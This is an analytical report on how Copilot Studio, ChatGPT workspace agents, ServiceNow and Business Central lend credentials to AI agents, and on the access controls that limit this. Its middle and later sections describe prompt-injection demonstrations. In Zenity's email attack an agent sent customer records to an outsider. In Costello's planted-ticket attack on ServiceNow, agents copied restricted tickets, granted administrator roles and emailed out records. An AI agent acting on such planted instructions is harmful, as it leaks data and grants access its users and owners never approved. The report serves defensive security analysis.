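Blocking maker-provided credentials most affects agents that run on a schedule or in the background. An agent that starts when an email arrives has no user present to sign in, so its tool calls fail. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide on reshmee.netlify.app, therefore tells makers always to use maker-provided credentials for such agents and to treat them like service accounts, with few privileges and regular monitoring. An organisation could move these agents to an environment that allows maker-provided credentials and block the option everywhere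 else. That is probably the best arrangement the control allows, but agents that read incoming messages unattended would still run with their makers' permissions, and these agents are especially exposed to prompt injection.

Microsoft has started to offer such agents their own accounts. Moore (2026) announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio in October, in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. According to Microsoft's post from the following month, *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, supported agents can have a Microsoft 365 account with scoped permissions and a directory profile. These accounts are much like the agent-owned accounts that OpenAI offers. They separate G from any employee's permissions, so an administrator can keep G small, and the agent need not lose access when its maker changes jobs. This is still setuid-style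 delegation, as it is with a service account.

### When the controls became available

Microsoft announced several release dates for the administrator's control, so the actual date is hard to establish. The IT company itelio reprinted a Microsoft notice to administrators that gave early August 2025 for a preview and that autumn for general availability. A notice of 27 August, preserved in cloudscout.one's *MC1142601* (2025), gave 19 September for general availability. Another, in cloudscout.one's *MC1168268* (2025), gave 30 October.

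Microsoft seems to have missed both dates. *RM566997* (2026), a Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry published on 2 July 2026, still lists the control as in development, with a preview in September 2025 and general availability in August 2026. Microsoft's release plan dates the preview to 3 September 2025, and a later notice reprinted by itelio gives 25 August 2026 for the full release. Most likely, administrators could use a preview from September 2025, and Microsoft scheduled the finished version for almost a year later. Microsoft's security researchers recommended the control in their February 2026 post, before the scheduled full release. The notices describe it as off by default, which is consistent with makers having both options until someone turns it on.

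Microsoft also plans to block makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on maker credentials. Makers could still build and test with their own sign-in, but Copilot Studio would check for maker credentials when they publish or share. According to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM566873* (2026), the feature was in development on 1 July 2026, with a preview due that month and general availability in September. It is unclear whether Microsoft met those dates, and its record with the credential control is a reason not to assume it did. The block would stop makers who forget to change a test setting, but it would also stop those who, like Duffy, knowingly rely on their own credentials.

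Microsoft may later restrict agents more broadly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) covers the company's October announcement of Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent only the authority an approved task requires, and only while the task requires it. Organisation-wide policies would also prevent the agent from gaining authority its user lacks, as the intersection rule does. Applying that limit to every tool would rule out useful agents like Duffy's as well as dangerous ones.

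### Demonstrations by security companies

Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has published the most serious attack. In *AgentFlayer*, researchers at Zenity Labs attacked a reduced copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had featured on its YouTube channel. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right representative. The researchers connected their copy to Salesforce, a system for customer records, and let an email from any sender start it.

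In an earlier test, the researchers had got the agent to reveal the names of its data sources and tools. They then emailed it injected instructions that used those names. The agent replied with all of the roughly ten rows in a file of account owners. After another email, it sent them dozens of customer records from Salesforce. No employee had to click on anything.

Zenity Labs does not say whose credentials the Salesforce tool used. But since an email started the agent and no user was there to sign in, the researchers had almost certainly stored the credentials beforehand, either the maker's or a substitute account's. Blocking sharing would not have helped, because the attacker only had to send an email. Removing maker-provided credentials would have prevented the attack, but only by keeping the agent from running at all.

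Limiting who the email tool could write to would have been a better defence. The agent only needed to email the company's own representatives, so a tool restricted to their addresses could have done the job without sending anything to the attacker. Microsoft's February post recommends using fixed recipients or approved domains instead of letting the model choose the address.

The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the problem critical and paid a reward of $8,000. The researchers concluded from their own tests that the fix mainly filters out known injection text, and they expect reworded attacks to get through. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses general suspicion of security companies' reports but treats this one as serious because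 Microsoft did. It also questions whether administrators could find such an attack in their logs, since they would hardly know what to search for. Zenity has since used the demonstration to promote a protection product for Copilot Studio.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a simpler test. Tenable, which also sells security products, built a travel agent that stored bookings with invented customers and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. The testers gave the agent a tool that fetches one reservation by its number, expecting this to limit each customer to a single booking. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the model called the tool three times and returned the card details for all three. Ruth's lookup by employee number has the same flaw.

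The agent could also update reservations so that customers could change their dates or number of guests. The update tool could write to the price field as well, and the testers reduced a price from $1,000 to $0. The agent's written instructions were meant to prevent misuse, but the tool did not enforce them.

Tenable does not identify the credentials behind the SharePoint connection, and reports no response from Microsoft. The result would be the same with a maker's account or a service account, as long as it could read every booking and edit the price. In a real travel company, customers would probably have no access to the SharePoint list, so the agent could not book anything with end-user credentials. The company would need something like Ruth's own-row tool, with no way to change the price. Tenable also recommends limiting updates to particular fields.

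In *Inside Copilot Studio*, BeyondTrust's researchers used sign-in logs and permission data to work out how the product's parts fit together, and found that connector requests seem to pass through a gateway that Microsoft runs. They then described a hypothetical agent that answers questions on Slack, a workplace chat service, about tickets in Jira, which software teams use to track their work. If the agent uses its maker's credentials and the company lets guest subcontractors into Slack, the guests can learn about tickets that they can't open in Jira. The reasoning is sound, but the researchers did not test it by attacking an agent. BeyondTrust reports no response from Microsoft to this example.

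None of the three companies tested the simplest case, in which an ordinary colleague runs an agent and reads something that only its maker is allowed to read. It hardly needs testing, because Microsoft documents that the feature works this way and Duffy's teammates rely on it.

There is no reliable public count of organisations with such agents. Maxwell-Stewart told TechNadu that least privilege is "the exception rather than the rule", but gave no figures. BeyondTrust has published a wider analysis, but IT Brief New Zealand reported that it came from the company's own Identity Security Insights product and covered AI agents in general, not only those on maker credentials. Microsoft's researchers write that they see these mistakes "repeatedly", also without numbers. An organisation can count its own cases with the Defender searches, which include one for published agents with author authentication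 and another for MCP tools on maker credentials. It would then have to check what each tool can do, because the results would include harmless tools such as a weather lookup as well as connections to every customer record.

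## ChatGPT workspace agents and agent-owned accounts

OpenAI released workspace agents in April 2026 for organisations that pay for ChatGPT. An employee describes a job in ordinary language, ChatGPT helps turn it into an agent, and colleagues can use the agent in ChatGPT or Slack. The agent can also run on a schedule or when another program starts it. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives examples from the company's own staff. One agent checks employees' software requests against the approved tools and files IT tickets. Another prepares the month-end accounts, and anyone on the accounting team can use it.

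According to the announcement, these agents work within the permissions set by their organisation, which may differ from those of the person running the agent. For each app the agent connects to, the agent's creator chooses between an end-user account, where everyone signs in as themselves, and an agent-owned account, where the agent uses one shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run. Copilot Studio offers nearly the same choice. The name "agent-owned" is a little misleading, because the account behind the connection can be the creator's personal one.

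OpenAI also uses "personal connections" in two opposite senses on the same help page. In the Slack instructions, it means connections where each user signs in, which the creator has to replace before the agent will work in Slack. In the warning to administrators, it means connections that use the creator's credentials for everyone. An administrator who assumes "personal" is the cautious option in both places would badly misread the warning.

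### Why Slack needs shared connections

Suppose Ruth's company keeps its leave table in a spreadsheet on Google Drive, and she rebuilds her leave agent in ChatGPT. If she chooses an end-user account for Drive, the agent asks Dana to sign in as herself and then finds nothing, because Dana can't open the spreadsheet. If Ruth switches to an agent-owned account, the agent can read it. She leaves the calendar on end-user accounts so that the agent can check Dana's appointments when Dana plans a week off.

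Ruth then adds the agent to a Slack channel where people ask HR questions. Every connection, including the calendar, must now be agent-owned. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who uses the agent. In ChatGPT, the run can pause while Dana signs in. People could in principle link their accounts beforehand, letting the agent use the stored sign-in of whoever posted the message, but OpenAI's documentation for these agents describes no such option. If Ruth connects her own calendar to keep that feature working, the agent answers Dana's question about a week off in June based on Ruth's appointments, and anybody in the channel can ask what Ruth is doing on Thursday.

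Slack also makes it less clear who the invoker is. A creator can have the agent respond only when someone mentions it, or to every message in the channel. With the latter setting, Dana can make the agent act with Ruth's authority by asking a colleague a question in the channel. OpenAI keeps the agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT but shares it across a channel in Slack, so something Dana tells the agent there may affect its answer to Bob.

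OpenAI recommends using a trusted Slack channel limited to company employees. It says its role-based access controls for these agents apply in ChatGPT, but doesn't say whether people in the Slack channel need the same permission to run the agent. If they don't, whoever can add people to the channel decides who can use the connected accounts.

Runs that another program starts have a similar problem. The program presents the access token of someone allowed to run the agent, and OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) advises choosing a token owner "that makes run attribution clear". Suppose a company starts an agent whenever somebody fills in a form on its website. A stranger supplies the text, an engineer's token starts the run, and the agent acts through an account that a sales manager connected. An investigator could use the engineer's name on the run to identify which system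 started it, but would learn very little about who wanted the result.

### What a service account changes

OpenAI warns administrators that if creators publish agents on their own credentials, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". It advises creators to connect a service account instead, "when possible" in one place and "always" in another, and to give that account only the access the agent needs.

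Suppose the IT department creates an account called hr-leave, and Ruth gives it access to only the leave spreadsheet. Ruth's own Drive account can also open salary reviews and disciplinary letters, so an agent connected through her account could reach those if somebody misled it. Connecting the agent through hr-leave prevents this, as long as that account's access stays narrow. If ten agents share one service account, each gets all the access that any of them needs.

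Drive's log will now show hr-leave, so nobody will mistake the agent's activity for Ruth's, but the log still won't show Dana. The connection can also keep working after Ruth leaves the company, but her departure then no longer prompts anyone to ask whether the agent should keep its access. The agent still has an owner, and OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what happens to the agent when its owner leaves.

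None of this changes what Dana can get from the spreadsheet. The service account protects Ruth's other files, but Ruth needs other controls to protect the colleagues whose balances are in the spreadsheet.

### Who may publish, and who may run

Administrators can grant separate permissions for using agents, building them, publishing them to the company's directory, and publishing them with agent-owned connections. They can therefore let everybody build agents but allow only a small, trained group to publish agents that share an account with their users. This is more selective than Copilot Studio's setting, which removes maker-provided credentials from a whole environment.

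The permission's scope is less clear. A creator can keep an agent private, open it to anyone in the organisation who has the link, list it in the directory, or invite particular people and groups. OpenAI describes the permission in terms of publishing and doesn't say whether it also covers links and invitations. If it doesn't, an administrator could bar Ruth from publishing her agent and she could still send the link to 2,000 people. Administrators should test this before relying on the permission.

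OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe a change from August under which a member keeps an eligible permission if any of her roles grants it, even if another role has it turned off. If the rule applies to publishing with agent-owned connections, turning that permission off for "HR staff" won't stop Ruth from publishing this way if she also has a role that allows it.

The audience setting limits how many people can exploit the attached authority. It is probably the most useful control when everyone in the audience is allowed to see everything the account can open. If only Ruth's four HR colleagues can run the agent, and they can all read the leave table, G \ U is empty. But the leave agent is for employees who can't read the table, so limiting the audience to HR would defeat its purpose.

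An agent's audience can also grow without the owner doing anything. When she shares it with a group, people gain access through the group when they join and lose that access when they leave, and workspace administrators manage the membership separately. An administrator who adds a contractor to "Support" may not know that the group can run an agent connected to the customer database. Removing the contractor from the group may not end his access, because he may still have it through another group, an individual invitation or workspace-wide sharing.

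Everyone who can chat with an agent can also read its instructions and see its tools. This lets colleagues check what the agent does before using it, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse it. In Zenity Labs' attack on a Copilot Studio agent, the researchers first had to get the agent to reveal the names of its tools and data sources. Dana can look up the tools on the agent's configuration page, along with the wording of any rule Ruth hopes will stop her.

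### Who approves a write

By default, an agent has to ask for approval each time before it uses an app to send, edit, post or delete something. Creators can change this to "Never ask", or set different rules for particular actions, depending on the app.

OpenAI doesn't specify who must approve these actions, and its security overview says only that they require "human approval". The most natural reading is that the request goes to whoever is running the agent. OpenAI's June release note on connected apps in general supports this reading, since it says that administrators choose when ChatGPT asks "members" before using an app.

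If that is right, approval can't protect the company from the invoker. Suppose the agent can edit the spreadsheet, and Dana asks it to change her balance from eleven days to twenty-one. The agent asks her to approve the change, and she does. The spreadsheet then records an edit by hr-leave that no one in HR has seen. To serve as a check on Dana, the approval request would have to go to Ruth or someone else responsible for the table, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe a way to do that. A creator could add this step outside the agent, for example by having it file a ticket that a person in HR must act on.

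Approval is much more useful against an outsider who uses prompt injection. If a forwarded medical certificate contains instructions for the agent to email the leave table to a stranger, Dana sees a request to send an email she never asked for. She may refuse it if she reads it and hasn't got used to clicking "yes". But reading the table isn't a write, so the default approval setting doesn't apply when Dana asks for Bob's balance.

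When an agent runs unattended, it is unclear who should be asked to approve its actions. In Slack, the documentation doesn't specify whether the request goes to the person who posted the message, anybody in the channel, or the creator. If an agent started by another program hasn't written anything, OpenAI tells developers to check whether the write action is approved automatically. This suggests that a pending approval pauses the run, which gives creators a reason to choose "Never ask" for the agents that people watch least. OpenAI advises approving only low-risk writes automatically.

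### Constraints on requests

Action constraints limit what an agent can do in an app. The creator describes a restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT generates a rule from it, and she reviews the rule before adding it to the agent. For example, a rule can allow email only to addresses at the company's own domain, or let the agent read only one document. Administrators can set similar limits for the whole workspace. OpenAI describes constraints as limits on the parameters that an app action accepts, so software presumably enforces them. That would make them much stronger than a sentence in the agent's instructions. Ruth should still test the generated rule, since it may be looser than she intended.

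They do not filter what the app sends back. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". The agent can still search for "reorganisation" and receive an email that has "confidential" in its first line. The rule also has the same weakness as Hardy's list of forbidden file names.

A rule that lists what the agent may do and blocks everything else is safer. Suppose Ruth connects her own Drive account but adds a constraint that lets the agent read only the leave spreadsheet. The agent then can't read her salary reviews, much as it couldn't with a service account, but the stored connection can still open them if somebody removes the constraint. In the earlier notation, the constraint shrinks T, whereas the service account shrinks G.

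But neither limits Dana to her own row. When she asks for her balance, the agent requests the leave spreadsheet, the app returns its contents, and the model picks out her row. The agent can send exactly the same request when she asks for Bob's balance. No constraint on requests can then block one and allow the other, because they differ only in what the model does with the result.

Ruth might replace the spreadsheet with a system that looks up one employee number at a time. The agent's requests would then differ by employee number, but the permitted number would have to depend on who is running the agent, and OpenAI describes no constraint that does this, so she would again need the own-row tool. Creators can add their own tools through MCP, but OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether such a tool, on an agent-owned connection, receives the identity of the person running the agent.

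Constraints work better against the outsider with the medical certificate. A rule that allows email only to company addresses stops the agent from emailing him the table. He could still get the data through a channel or shared folder that guests can open, so Ruth has to consider every app the agent can write to.

### What the logs record

OpenAI gives Enterprise and Edu customers logs of every agent run, every change to an agent, the messages an agent writes, and its calls to connected apps. The logs also record "connector OAuth resolution", which probably means how the platform determined which sign-in to use for a call. An investigator who finds an unexpected read by hr-leave in Drive's log could use these records to find the run that caused it. OpenAI aims to log nearly all events within half an hour, and organisations can feed them into their own monitoring systems.

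That should be easier than matching timestamps between two companies' products, though it's unclear from the overview whether the record of a Slack run includes the name of the person who posted the message. Ruth, as the creator, can see much less. Her analytics page shows how many people used the agent and how often it ran. If one of them asked for 300 colleagues' balances in a single request, that would count as one run.

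### Editing an agent that uses someone else's account

An owner can invite colleagues to edit her agent as well as chat with it. OpenAI divides the rights as follows:

| Right | Chat only | Editor | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent, read its instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the instructions and files, publish a new version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add or update supported apps | No | Yes, unless the agent is live in Slack | Yes |
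| Set up channels and custom MCP tools | No | No | Yes |
| Give others editing rights, change workspace-wide access, delete the agent | No | No | Yes |

Suppose Ruth connects the agent through her own Drive account and makes Bob an editor so that he can keep the holiday rules up to date. Bob can't open the salary reviews in Ruth's Drive. But he can rewrite the agent's instructions so that it summarises the reviews, and then publish and run the new version. Unless a constraint stops it, the agent reads the files with Ruth's permissions. Bob could also expose private data by accident. If he thinks the instruction to disclose only the caller's own balance is redundant and deletes it, the next version may disclose everybody's.

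Linux clears a program's setuid bit when an unprivileged process writes to the program. OpenAI's documentation, however, doesn't describe any step that disconnects the owner's account, or asks her to confirm it again, when an editor publishes a new version of an agent.

Bob may be able to reach Ruth's files without publishing his changes. Editors can preview a draft, and the preview takes real actions in the connected apps. OpenAI tells developers to check in Preview that an agent can write to its destination before they let another program start it. The help page doesn't specify whose account an agent-owned connection uses when an editor runs the preview. If it still uses Ruth's account, Bob could test his new instructions on her files before any colleague sees the changed agent.

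Once an agent is live in Slack, OpenAI lets only the owner add or update its apps, so Bob can't give it access to another one. He can still rewrite the instructions for how it uses the existing apps, and people in the Slack channel will then be using his version with Ruth's account.

OpenAI writes that editors "may only attach certain app accounts or shared skills that belong to the owner". Although worded as a limit, this implies that an editor can attach some of the owner's accounts to an agent, and the page doesn't explain whether the owner has to agree. It also doesn't explain whether an editor's right to configure apps includes loosening a constraint or changing "Always ask" to "Never ask". The owner can transfer an agent, and people can duplicate agents, but the page doesn't explain whether the connected accounts go with them.

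Version history helps with some of this, since Ruth can see what Bob changed and republish the earlier version. But she has to notice the change first, and the help page doesn't mention any alert to the owner when someone else publishes. Owners can also give editing rights to a whole group, which lets new members rewrite the agent without a separate invitation. An owner who wants others to maintain the instructions would be wise to connect a service account before inviting them, so that an editor's mistake can't expose her other files.

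### Where OpenAI has chosen differently, and what nobody has tested

Some OpenAI features let members share a task or website across a company without sharing their own permissions. When a member shares a scheduled task, using a feature released in August 2026, recipients get instructions they can adapt, and anyone who schedules an event-triggered copy needs their own connection to the app. Visitors to some websites that members build in ChatGPT approve read-only access to their own accounts, and the site can use only what each visitor is already allowed to see.

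Team tasks, which arrived in September, instead use connections to company tools that an administrator sets up and a team owner can enable for the whole team. OpenAI states that the connected account determines what a task can reach. Having an administrator choose the account, rather than an individual creator, should reduce the number of personal accounts that employees lend out by mistake. But teammates can still reach whatever the connected account can, including things they couldn't open themselves.

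There is little independent evidence about workspace agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger* describes a flaw that let an outsider create a new agent under an employee's account. Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, Zenity believes the flaw affected every organisation whose employees had already connected apps to workspace agents. The finding about agent creation is serious, but the researchers did not test what colleagues can do with an existing agent that uses an agent-owned account.

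Nobody appears to have published such a test or reported an incident in which an invoker misused one of these accounts. OpenAI's warning already covers the basic case, so it would be more useful to test behavior the documentation doesn't describe. A company could do much of this with two employees and a harmless file that only one of them can read. They could check who receives an approval request in Slack, whether an editor's preview opens the owner's file, and whether a creator without the special publishing permission can still share the agent by link.

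## ServiceNow and Business Central, where the builder chooses whose permissions apply

Duffy's agent read ServiceNow tickets from outside, through a sign-in that Copilot Studio stored for him. Customers can also build agents inside ServiceNow itself, with AI Agent Studio. These agents work on records already in the platform, so the creator doesn't have to give them her sign-in. She chooses whether the agent runs as whoever invokes it or as an account that exists only for agents.

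ServiceNow groups permissions into roles, and one person may have several. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes three settings that use them. An access list determines which roles let someone invoke the agent. The user identity determines whose roles the agent has while it runs. Role masking, which the ServiceNow page calls role filtering, limits the invoker's roles to those on an approved list. ServiceNow warns that people often mistake the access list, which only controls who can invoke the agent, for a limit on what the agent can do.

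### One request through two identities

Suppose Ruth's company moves the leave table into ServiceNow, where a role called `leave_reader` gives read access to every row. Ruth has that role and another called `salary_reader`, while Dana has neither. Everyone in the company has the role `employee`. Ruth rebuilds her agent and puts `employee` on its access list so that all 2,000 employees can use it.

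She first puts `leave_reader` on the approved list and keeps the user identity at its default, "dynamic user", which gives the agent the roles of whoever invokes it. When Dana asks how many days of leave she has left, ServiceNow checks the access list and starts the agent. It then compares Dana's roles with the approved list and finds no match, so the agent can't open the table and the lookup fails.

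Ruth then switches to an "AI user". An administrator creates an account of this type, `leave-bot`, and gives it `leave_reader`. The access list still lets Dana use the agent, but the agent now runs as `leave-bot`, so the tool can read the table and Dana gets her answer.

| Invoker | Invoker's roles | Agent's roles as a dynamic user, with `leave_reader` approved | Agent's roles as the AI user `leave-bot` |
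|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | `employee` | None | `leave_reader` |
| Ruth | `employee`, `leave_reader`, `salary_reader` | `leave_reader` | `leave_reader` |

Masking makes no difference for Dana, but it limits what the agent can do when Ruth runs it. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, an agent without a mask inherits all the roles of the person who triggered it. If a medical certificate with hidden instructions misled an unmasked agent during one of Ruth's runs, the agent could look up salaries, which the mask prevents.

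ServiceNow allows masks only on dynamic users because their roles change with each invoker, and the creator can't know in advance who that will be. `leave-bot` has the same roles in every run, so an administrator who thinks it has too many can remove some from the account. This reasoning works as long as each agent has its own AI user. If Ruth's agent shares `leave-bot` with one that needs salary records, both agents can read salaries, and Ruth can't add a mask to her agent.

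In the earlier notation, a masked dynamic user runs with U ∩ A and an AI user runs with G. ServiceNow added AI users in two platform updates, Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that they are for agents that need more permissions than the invoker has, or different ones. An AI user is a kind of service account, so a creator can't expose her personal files by forgetting to change a setting after testing, as makers can in Copilot Studio.

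The choice is also open to fewer people, because ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* requires an administrator's role, which somebody in Duffy's position would probably not have. But the instructions don't mention any check that the administrator has the roles of the AI user she selects. While an ordinary UNIX user can lend a program only her own authority, a creator in AI Agent Studio may be able to attach roles she has never had and then run the agent herself.

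A creator can also weaken a mask without removing it. ServiceNow supplies some agents with a minimum list of approved roles, and each business unit that uses the agent can add its own. These additions don't give anyone new roles, because the mask only removes roles from the invoker. But as more units add to the list, the agent can keep more of a senior employee's roles when she runs it, and anyone who misleads the agent during that run can exploit them. An administrator with enough access can also tick "allow all roles", although ServiceNow advises against it.

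### When one agent calls another

ServiceNow customers can combine several agents into a workflow, and the platform then repeats its checks at each level. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives the order:

1. It checks the workflow's access list against the invoker's roles.
2. It applies the workflow's mask, if there is one.
3. It checks the agent's access list against the roles that remain.
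4. It applies the agent's mask.
5. It checks the tool's access list against what is left after that.
6. It applies the tool's mask, which only one type of tool can have.

If every component runs as a dynamic user, the set of roles can only shrink from one component to the next, as in Red Hat's demonstration. If any component runs as an AI user, the AI user's roles replace them. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that when a workflow running as an AI user calls a dynamic agent, the agent's mask applies to the AI user's roles. The AI user is then that agent's invoker, and Dana's roles have no effect on the agent's permissions.

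Suppose HR has a salary agent that only HR staff may invoke and that runs as a dynamic user. Someone else builds a workflow for new employees that calls the salary agent, opens it to the whole company, and sets it to run as an AI user with HR's roles. When Dana starts the workflow, ServiceNow checks the AI user against the salary agent's access list. The check passes, so the agent can read salaries. Whether Dana sees any of them depends on what the workflow returns to her. The salary agent's own settings haven't changed, so an administrator who opens them will still see "HR staff" and "dynamic user". To find attached authority, the administrator also has to check everything that can call the agent.

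ServiceNow's rules also give creators a reason to choose AI users. A run succeeds only if the invoker or the relevant AI user passes the access lists of every component in the workflow, even components the request doesn't need. If Dana fails one, the whole run fails, and the quickest fix is probably to choose an AI user with enough roles to pass them all.

Some agents start on an automatic trigger, with no human invoker. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, a dynamic agent with an automatic trigger runs in a "system session", and its mask still applies. The page doesn't specify which roles a system session has. If the session has many roles, the mask may be the only thing limiting the agent to the access its task needs.

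An access list matters most when the agent has an AI user, because everyone on the list can then use that account's roles. The options include all signed-in users and "public", which also admits guests. ServiceNow advises customers to use "public" sparingly. In its Australia release, new installations block access to any agent that doesn't have its own access list. Customers who upgrade have to opt in to that rule.

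### The intersection rule in Business Central

Business Central is Microsoft's software for accounting, sales and stock. Its agents have accounts and permissions of their own, like ServiceNow's AI users, but an agent can't use those permissions for somebody who lacks them. When a person schedules a task, Business Central runs it under the intersection rule, with only the permissions that both the person and the agent have. Microsoft gives this example in its preview documentation:

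| Operation | Who has the permission | During the task |
|---|---|---|
| See or change customer records | Both | Allowed |
| Delete customer records | Only the user | Blocked |
| Post sales orders | Only the user | Blocked |
| See items | Only the agent | Blocked |

In ServiceNow, an agent with a fixed AI user could read the items in the last row for this user. Business Central blocks that access, which also rules out useful agents that depend on it, such as Ruth's. Workday, which makes HR and finance software, offers both arrangements. An agent acting for a user has only the permissions that it and the user share, while an agent working in the background uses its own permissions.

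Business Central also limits who can change an agent's permissions. Suppose a sales agent has the same set of permissions in a corporate group's American and European companies. An administrator can change that set only if she has permission to manage agents in both companies. This prevents an administrator of one company from expanding what the agent can do in the other.

The intersection rule has a documented exception. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* says Business Central's agents may stop to ask a person to verify information, approve a draft or resolve a problem. After someone answers, the task continues with that person's permissions, even if somebody else scheduled it.

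Suppose Dana may prepare sales orders but not post them, while Bob and the agent may do both. Dana schedules a task for a new order. The agent can't post the order, because Dana can't. It then asks whether the delivery address is correct, and Bob, who happens to see the request, confirms it. The agent can now post the order on Bob's permissions. (Microsoft mentions only the permissions of the person who answers, but the agent's own limits presumably still apply.)

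This arrangement makes sense for a company where clerks prepare orders and managers approve them. In ChatGPT, the approval request seems to go to whoever is running the agent, so it can't act as a check on that person. In Business Central, a manager can answer, and the task continues on authority the manager has. But Bob may think he has only confirmed an address. If Dana's task tells the agent to post the order as soon as the address is right, his answer supplies the permission she lacked. Microsoft writes that the intersection ensures agents "never exceed the privileges of the user who scheduled the task", but this is no longer true once Bob has answered. Bob would need to see what the agent will do next, as well as the question it has asked.

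The exception can also reduce what the agent is allowed to do. If a junior colleague answers a request from a manager's task, the agent continues with the junior colleague's permissions and may be unable to finish the task.

### Planted text and a more privileged invoker

An agent that runs with its invoker's permissions can't give Dana access she lacks when she runs it. But it can still benefit someone with less access than the invoker. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the business software security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow in 2025.

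He set up a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He put an instruction in the description of her ticket, asking any agent that read it for the text of a second ticket that she wasn't allowed to open. An administrator then used an agent on her ticket. This agent was meant to read and categorise tickets, but it could call on another agent that could change records. The agents read the restricted ticket with the administrator's permissions and copied its contents into the user's ticket, where she could see them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

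The agents could work together because of a feature called agent discovery. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents published to the same chat channel into one team and let them find each other. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents out of the system.

ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that it intended these behaviours, and updated its documentation to explain them. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he called the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug. Every permission check had worked correctly, because the administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets. But the user received text she had no right to read, so the agents were confused deputies even though no creator had given them any authority.

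The harm grows with the invoker's access. The person who wrote the planted text can gain up to (U ∩ T) \ W, where W is the set of permissions that person already holds. The administrator who categorised the ticket put at risk nearly everything the agents' tools could reach, whereas a junior support worker doing the same might have put very little at risk.

Role masking would have stopped the agents from granting the administrator role, provided that the approved list left out any role that allows it. It would have given the restricted ticket less protection. An agent that categorises everybody's tickets needs a role that can read them, and if that role can also edit them, the mask has to allow everything the attack needs. The stricter rule David C describes, which reduces an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, would have prevented the copying. But it would probably also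 have stopped the agent from categorising the ticket, if only support staff may do that.

AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text can't call on one that edits records. It also recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each of a tool's actions beforehand. Costello writes that his attacks worked only when the tools ran without such approval. It would also help to limit the tool to writing in the category field of the ticket it is handling, because the agents would then have had nowhere to put the stolen text.

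AppOmni (2025) announced a product to defend against such attacks on 19 November, the same month as the press coverage, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The demonstration is still convincing, because ServiceNow accepted the description of how its agents behave. The demonstration doesn't show how many customers have a similar combination of agents, or whether anyone has used the technique against those customers.

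### An invoker the platform had wrongly identified

Access lists, masks and intersections all start from the invoker's permissions, so they depend on the platform knowing who the invoker is. In October 2025 Costello reported a flaw in ServiceNow, which he named BodySnatcher, that broke this assumption. According to ServiceNow's description, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, someone who hadn't signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do.

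The flaw affected Now Assist AI Agents, the company's application for agents, and the Virtual Agent API, which lets other programs, such as Slack, send messages to ServiceNow's chatbot.

| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

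These are AppOmni's figures. The official record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists the same fixes but gives 5.0.26 as the first affected version of the agents application. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and NIST gave it 9.8 on an older version of the same scale.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October for most of the systems it hosts and supplied updates to customers who run their own. The public database entry followed on 12 January 2026. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no known exploitation that January.

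AppOmni traces the flaw to connections that ServiceNow had added to let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These connections used the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address alone as proof of the user's identity. They skipped the customer's usual sign-in checks, including any second factor such as a phone code.

By Costello's account, the impersonation alone would have done fairly little damage. At worst, an outsider could have tried to trick support staff by writing to them in an employee's name, without seeing their replies. The agents made it serious because ServiceNow supplied every customer of the application with an example agent that could create records in any table. Costello showed that an outsider posing as an administrator could use this agent to create an administrator account of his own. The agent's tool was in supervised mode and asked for approval,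 but the outsider could approve the request as the administrator. Supervised mode, which AppOmni recommends as a defense against planted text, therefore depends on the platform correctly identifying who is approving.

The same is true of the intersection rule. An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate will choose somebody with every role. U then contains everything, and U ∩ A is just A. The access list also lets him in. The only remaining limit is the one the creator set on the agent itself, through a mask or a narrow AI user. Ruth's `leave-bot` would have exposed the leave table to an impostor, but it couldn't have created an administrator. An agent that runs as a dynamic user without a mask has no such limit, though that arrangement is otherwise the easiest to reason about.

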